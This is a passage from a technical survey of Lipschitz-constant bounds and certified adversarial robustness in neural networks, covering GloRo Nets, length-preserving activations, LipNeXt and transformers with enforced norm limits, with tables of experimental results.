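Farnia and colleagues' gains are consistent with Liang and Huang's results because the two studies added norm control to different kinds of training. Liang and Huang added it to ordinary training and found no robustness beyond the smallest attacks. Farnia and colleagues added it to adversarial training, which had already made the networks robust on the training images, and found that more of that robustness carried over to test images. Spectral normalisation may have helped by reducing overfitting, as other regularisers do. If so, the gains are weak evidence on whether a large product makes a network easier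 to attack.

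## Networks trained to keep the product small

Ordinary training lowers the error on the training images without constraining the product of the layers' norms, so the product is unlikely to end up close to the true Lipschitz constant. The norm penalties in the last section only partly changed this, because they acted on the layers one at a time and batch normalisation could undo them. Several groups have instead trained networks to keep the product over all the layers small, often with activation functions chosen to suit it. If the product is close to the true constant in these networks, then much of its looseness in other networks comes from how they were trained.

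### Lowering the product without changing the function

Take a network with one input and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x), and give the units outgoing weights a and 1 − a. The output is ReLU(x) whatever a is, so the true constant is 1. The product of the spectral norms is

√2 × √(a² + (1 − a)²)

which is 201 at a = 101 and exactly 1 at a = 1/2. The training loss is the same for every a, so its gradient never moves the weights along this line. If we add a small multiple of the product to the loss, gradient descent takes a to 1/2. The bound falls from 201 to 1, and every output stays the same.

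An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its data, so it can have many directions like this one. Kuang and colleagues therefore expect that penalising the product will tighten the bound for a much wider class of networks than the linear ones covered by their proof. In *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, Kuang and Lin (2026) conclude that training a network and certifying it together is easier than certifying an arbitrary network, a result they call counterintuitive. This is compatible with the hardness results because those concern the worst case, while training only has to reach one network on which a fast method does well.

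### GloRo: the product as an extra class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers this way. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have one output for each class and an extra output that means "not certified". For an attack size ε, the network handles an image as follows.

1. It computes the ordinary scores and finds the highest-scoring class j.
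2. For each class i, it takes an upper bound Kᵢ on the Lipschitz constant of that class's score. This is the product of the layer norms, with only the row for class i in the last layer.
3. It adds (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) × ε to the score of every class i other than j. The largest result becomes the score of the extra output.
4. If the extra output has the highest score, the network declines to answer. Otherwise it predicts j, and no perturbation of length ε or less can change that prediction.

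Suppose the scores are 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and ε is 0.1. If K is 5 for both classes, the extra output is 4 + (5 + 5) × 0.1 = 5, which is below 6, so the network outputs "cat". If K is 15 for both, the extra output is 4 + (15 + 15) × 0.1 = 7, and the network abstains.

Training uses the ordinary classification loss. "Not certified" is never the correct label, so the loss is high whenever the extra output is high, and it falls if the margin grows or the product shrinks. Multiplying all the scores by 10 can't turn an uncertified prediction into a certified one, because it also multiplies every Kᵢ by 10. Shrinking the convolutions and letting batch normalisation scale the outputs back up wouldn't help either, because the product has to include every layer, including batch normalisation. Tsuzuku and colleagues' earlier method was similar, but it added √2 × ε × L to the score of every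 wrong class. Leino and colleagues point out that this also penalises classes whose boundaries are far from the image.

To check how tight the product had become, they used an optimiser to search for the steepest places in the trained networks.

| Dataset | Upper bound from the product | Largest slope found | Average largest slope found near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
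| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

In the GloRo networks, the largest slope found was 83%, 70% and 47% of the upper bound, so the bound is too large by a factor of at most 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1. The average slope near test images was between 6% and 35% of the bound. In networks with ordinary training, the upper bound was several orders of magnitude larger, and the average slope near test images was close to 0% of it.

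Kuang and colleagues say the bound is tight because the product can be lowered along directions that barely change the function. That can't be the whole explanation, because the functions changed too. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinary and GloRo networks. The attack is PGD with limited Euclidean length, and "certified" means that the prediction is correct and provably unchanged by any attack within that limit.

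| Dataset and attack length | Training | No attack | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.2 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | Ordinary | 85.7 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.14 | Ordinary | 35.9 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |

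The ordinary MNIST network kept 96.9% accuracy against PGD attacks of length 0.3, although its product was too large to certify any image. PGD may have missed some successful attacks, but it is unlikely to have missed them on nearly every image. The large product therefore gave almost no information about this network's vulnerability to attacks of that size.

GloRo training also raised accuracy under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 from 31.9% to 69.2%, a much larger gain than Liang and Huang found with norm penalties. GloRo training compares the whole product with the margin, and it controls the same Euclidean norm that the attacks use. However, the GloRo networks in the table also use a different activation, so the gain may not come entirely from controlling the product.

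The remaining looseness in the bound lowers certified accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, replacing the upper bound with the largest slope found would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%.

GloRo networks rely on a global bound, although an attack on a real image depends only on the slope near that image. Leino and colleagues prove that a robust classifier doesn't need to be steep in the empty space between classes, although Roth and colleagues had argued that an ideal one might be. Suppose a network's local constants certify a finite set of images from two classes at distance ε. Any two of these images with different labels must then be more than 2ε apart. If every point in space takes the label of its nearest image, each image is more than ε from the border between the two labels. The distance to this border, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a function with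 Lipschitz constant 1 that certifies every image in the set at distance ε.

The proof says that such a function exists, not that training will find it or that it will classify new images well.

### What ReLU networks with small norms cannot fit

If every layer has norm 1, a small change to the image can't grow as it passes through the network, and every ReLU unit that is off can shrink it. If each layer halves the squared length of the change, only 1/32 of the length is left after ten layers. The scores then react weakly to the image, which makes it hard to build up a margin. The gradients used in training pass back through the same matrices and shrink too, an effect called gradient attenuation. Raising every norm to √2 would restore the length, but the product over ten layers would then be 32 for a function whose slope is still about 1.

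ReLU networks whose layer norms are all at most 1 can't represent some simple functions, such as |x|, which has slope −1 at x = −1 and slope 1 at x = 1. Such a network can reach a slope of size 1 only if no layer shrinks the change it receives, so every unit that responds to x must be on at both points. A first-layer unit that is on at −1 and 1 is also on everywhere in between, because its input changes along a straight line. The first layer's output therefore follows a straight line too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The network's output is then a straight line from −1 to 1, so it can't bend at 0.

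*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits this limitation to Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) and Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019). According to Leino and colleagues, Huster and colleagues also found that penalising the weight norms of a two-layer network gave poor results on MNIST.

This limits how much looseness training can remove from a ReLU network. We can write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has a product of 2 and a true Lipschitz constant of 1, and no other choice of weights brings the product down to 1. Shi and colleagues show how the excess can compound, using the function 1/2 − |x − 1/2| for x between 0 and 1, which also has constant 1 and product 2. Applying this function to its own output changes nothing, so 20 copies in a row still have constant 1, but their product is about a million.

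Activations that preserve the length of every change in their input avoid the problem. MinMax sorts the hidden values in pairs, so it reorders values without deleting any. To compute |x| with MinMax, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2. MinMax returns −|x|/√2 and |x|/√2, and the last layer multiplies these by −1/√2 and 1/√2 and adds them to get |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the product equals the true Lipschitz constant. Anil and colleagues proposed sorting activations of this kind, and networks that use them can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz bound.

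GloRo networks use the MinMax activation because it performed substantially better than ReLU. With ReLU, these networks still matched or beat the certified accuracy of two earlier certified-training methods.

Shi and colleagues keep ReLU and change the product instead. Two units with opposite inputs, such as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), can't both be on. Their refined product leaves out every combination of units that contains such a pair, and gives exactly 1 for their example and for any number of copies. They prove that ReLU networks with a fixed refined product can approximate sufficiently smooth functions as closely as desired by adding layers. The difficulty with ReLU therefore comes partly from how the plain product counts units.

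### Cosine and sine activations with a penalty on the product

Kuang and colleagues replace ReLU with a function that turns each hidden value x into two outputs, cos x and sin x. The slopes of these outputs are −sin x and cos x, and their squares always add up to 1. A small change to x therefore keeps its length at every x, and no unit can block it the way an inactive ReLU does.

The pair also removes the need for biases. Two sine waves with biases b₁ and b₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ combine as

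w₁ sin(x + b₁) + w₂ sin(x + b₂) = A cos x + B sin x

where A = w₁ sin b₁ + w₂ sin b₂ and B = w₁ cos b₁ + w₂ cos b₂. For two waves that cancel, as in the earlier sine example, A and B are both zero, so the cancellation is visible in the weights. Each hidden value also has a trainable scale λ and produces λ cos(x/λ) and λ sin(x/λ). This changes the frequency of the waves without changing their steepest slope, and it lets training rebalance the layers.

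Training minimises the ordinary loss plus μ times the product of the spectral norms. From time to time, the method multiplies μ by the ratio of this product to the target bound, so μ grows when the product is above the target and shrinks when it is below.

Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers for ten targets between 10 and 100. They compared their method with ReLU networks under the same penalty and with four designs that build the bound into the layers. Two of these are Sandwich, whose layers satisfy LipSDP's matrix condition by construction, and CPL (convex potential layers). A CPL layer computes

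h − (2/‖W‖²) × W ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

If W is a single number, the layer's slope is 1 when the unit is off and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is on, so the layer preserves the size of a small change in its input even though it contains a ReLU. The table shows training loss in millionths for five of the targets.

| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine and sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
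| 10 | 440 | 305 | 3,300 | 548 |
| 16.7 | 41.7 | 31.6 | 322 | 36.6 |
| 21.5 | 9.85 | 12.5 | 83.9 | 8.97 |
| 46.4 | 0.80 | 3.60 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.29 | 0.015 | 0.0084 |

CPL had the lowest loss at the three tightest targets (10, 12.9 and 16.7), and the cosine-sine networks had the lowest at the other seven. ReLU with the penalty had a higher loss than cosine and sine at every target, 6 times as high at a target of 10 and 1.8 times as high at 100, but it beat all four built-in designs at the three loosest targets. The penalty alone therefore works fairly well when the bound is loose, and the choice of activation matters more as the bound tightens.

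Despite these differences in loss, test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target. A lower loss further down the table also doesn't mean a safer network. If every image had the average loss and only one rival class mattered, the cosine-sine network with a bound of 10 would have a margin of about 7.5 and a certified radius of 0.53. With a bound of 100, the margin would be about 18.6 but the radius only 0.13.

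Their other experiment used autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image into d numbers and rebuild it from them. The bound was 1. To rebuild images perfectly, an autoencoder has to preserve the distances between them, which takes a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so any looseness in the product limits what the network can do. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which gives the smallest error any linear method with an offset can reach. The cosine-sine networks had 12% to 24% less training error than PCA for d from 8 to 128. None of the other methods did noticeably better than PCA. ReLU with the penalty matched it at d = 8 and had 40% more error at d = 128. The constraints weren't quite the same, because the networks could learn their own way of measuring distance while PCA used the Euclidean norm.

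Both experiments used MNIST and measured how well networks fit data under a bound, not how well they resist attacks. The results are evidence that the product can be a workable constraint for small networks, but they do not show whether the method scales to photographs.

### Certified accuracy of larger networks

Designers of larger networks usually build the bound into each layer. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its singular values are all 1. If every matrix is square and orthogonal and every activation preserves length, the Jacobian of the whole stack is orthogonal at every input, and the product bound of 1 is exact at any depth. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which certifies networks that label every pixel of an image, reports that such constraints add little to the training time.

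Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*. Their training updates keep the matrices orthogonal. They also prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of the channels. Its activation takes the absolute value of some of the hidden values.

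The table gives its best results in per cent. The CIFAR networks also trained on synthetic images from a generative model.

| Dataset | No attack | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Without synthetic images, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack length of 0.14 was 73.2%, compared with 58.4% for GloRo in 2021. A separate ImageNet network, trained for attacks of length 1, was 41.0% accurate without an attack and 22.4% certified. Its accuracy without an attack is still far below that of ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights and gets roughly 76% on ImageNet.

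Hu and colleagues raised the depth from 8 to 128 layers on 400 of the ImageNet classes, with the width fixed. Certified accuracy against perturbations of length 1 rose from 22.4% to 26.8%, with nearly all of the gain in the first 32 layers. Under the 2013 argument, sensitivity should build up with depth, but here each added layer multiplies the product by 1.

The main alternative to these networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods against Euclidean attacks. Smoothing certified more images than GloRo on CIFAR-10 (64.2%), but its guarantee holds only with high probability. It also took more than ten hours to certify the test set, which Leino and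 colleagues did with GloRo in under half a second.

A guarantee in the Euclidean norm may offer little protection against attacks measured in other norms. Liang and Huang attacked a published CIFAR-10 network with orthogonal convolutions and sorting activations. It was 72.2% accurate on unaltered images but only 8.4% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 per pixel value, while the best defences at the time reached 59.5%. But the network was built for Euclidean attacks, and this attack can have a Euclidean length of up to √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about 12 times the length of 0.14 at which such networks are usually certified. The result shows that a small product doesn't protect against attacks this large, but it doesn't contradict the network's guarantee. Liang and Huang also object that sorting activations and orthogonal layers change the architecture, so any gain in robustness may not come from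 the smaller norms.

### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested norm limits on small classifiers and language models. The bound for attention layers given earlier also comes from this paper. They compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers that both reached about 45% accuracy. One had capped singular values and a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other had ordinary weight decay and a bound of 7,619. These bounds use the root-mean-square norm and correspond to products of about 0.87 and 435 in the Euclidean norm. Under Euclidean attacks on 2,000 test images, the capped network lost accuracy more slowly and took larger perturbations to fool. The two networks were also trained with different optimisers, so the cap may not be the only cause.

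For the language models, Newhouse and colleagues rescaled GELU and attention so that a finite bound exists, removed layer normalisation, and replaced the sums in residual blocks with weighted averages. They limited the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. To compute the bound, they first bounded the size of the tokens at each layer and then combined the layers' constants. The bound applies to the largest root-mean-square size of any token.

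The table shows results for models with 145 million weights. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Limit on each matrix norm | Bound for the whole model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | None | 39.4% |

The constrained model needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text to match the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the constrained model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the constrained model seems to operate far from its worst case.

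These transformers don't show whether training can make the bound tight at this scale. The method limited each matrix separately, and with a limit of 16, the training objective included nothing to reduce the whole model's bound. With a limit of 1, the bound stayed small, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. Much smaller transformers did better. One trained on Shakespeare's text kept its bound below 2 and reached a lower loss than a standard baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.
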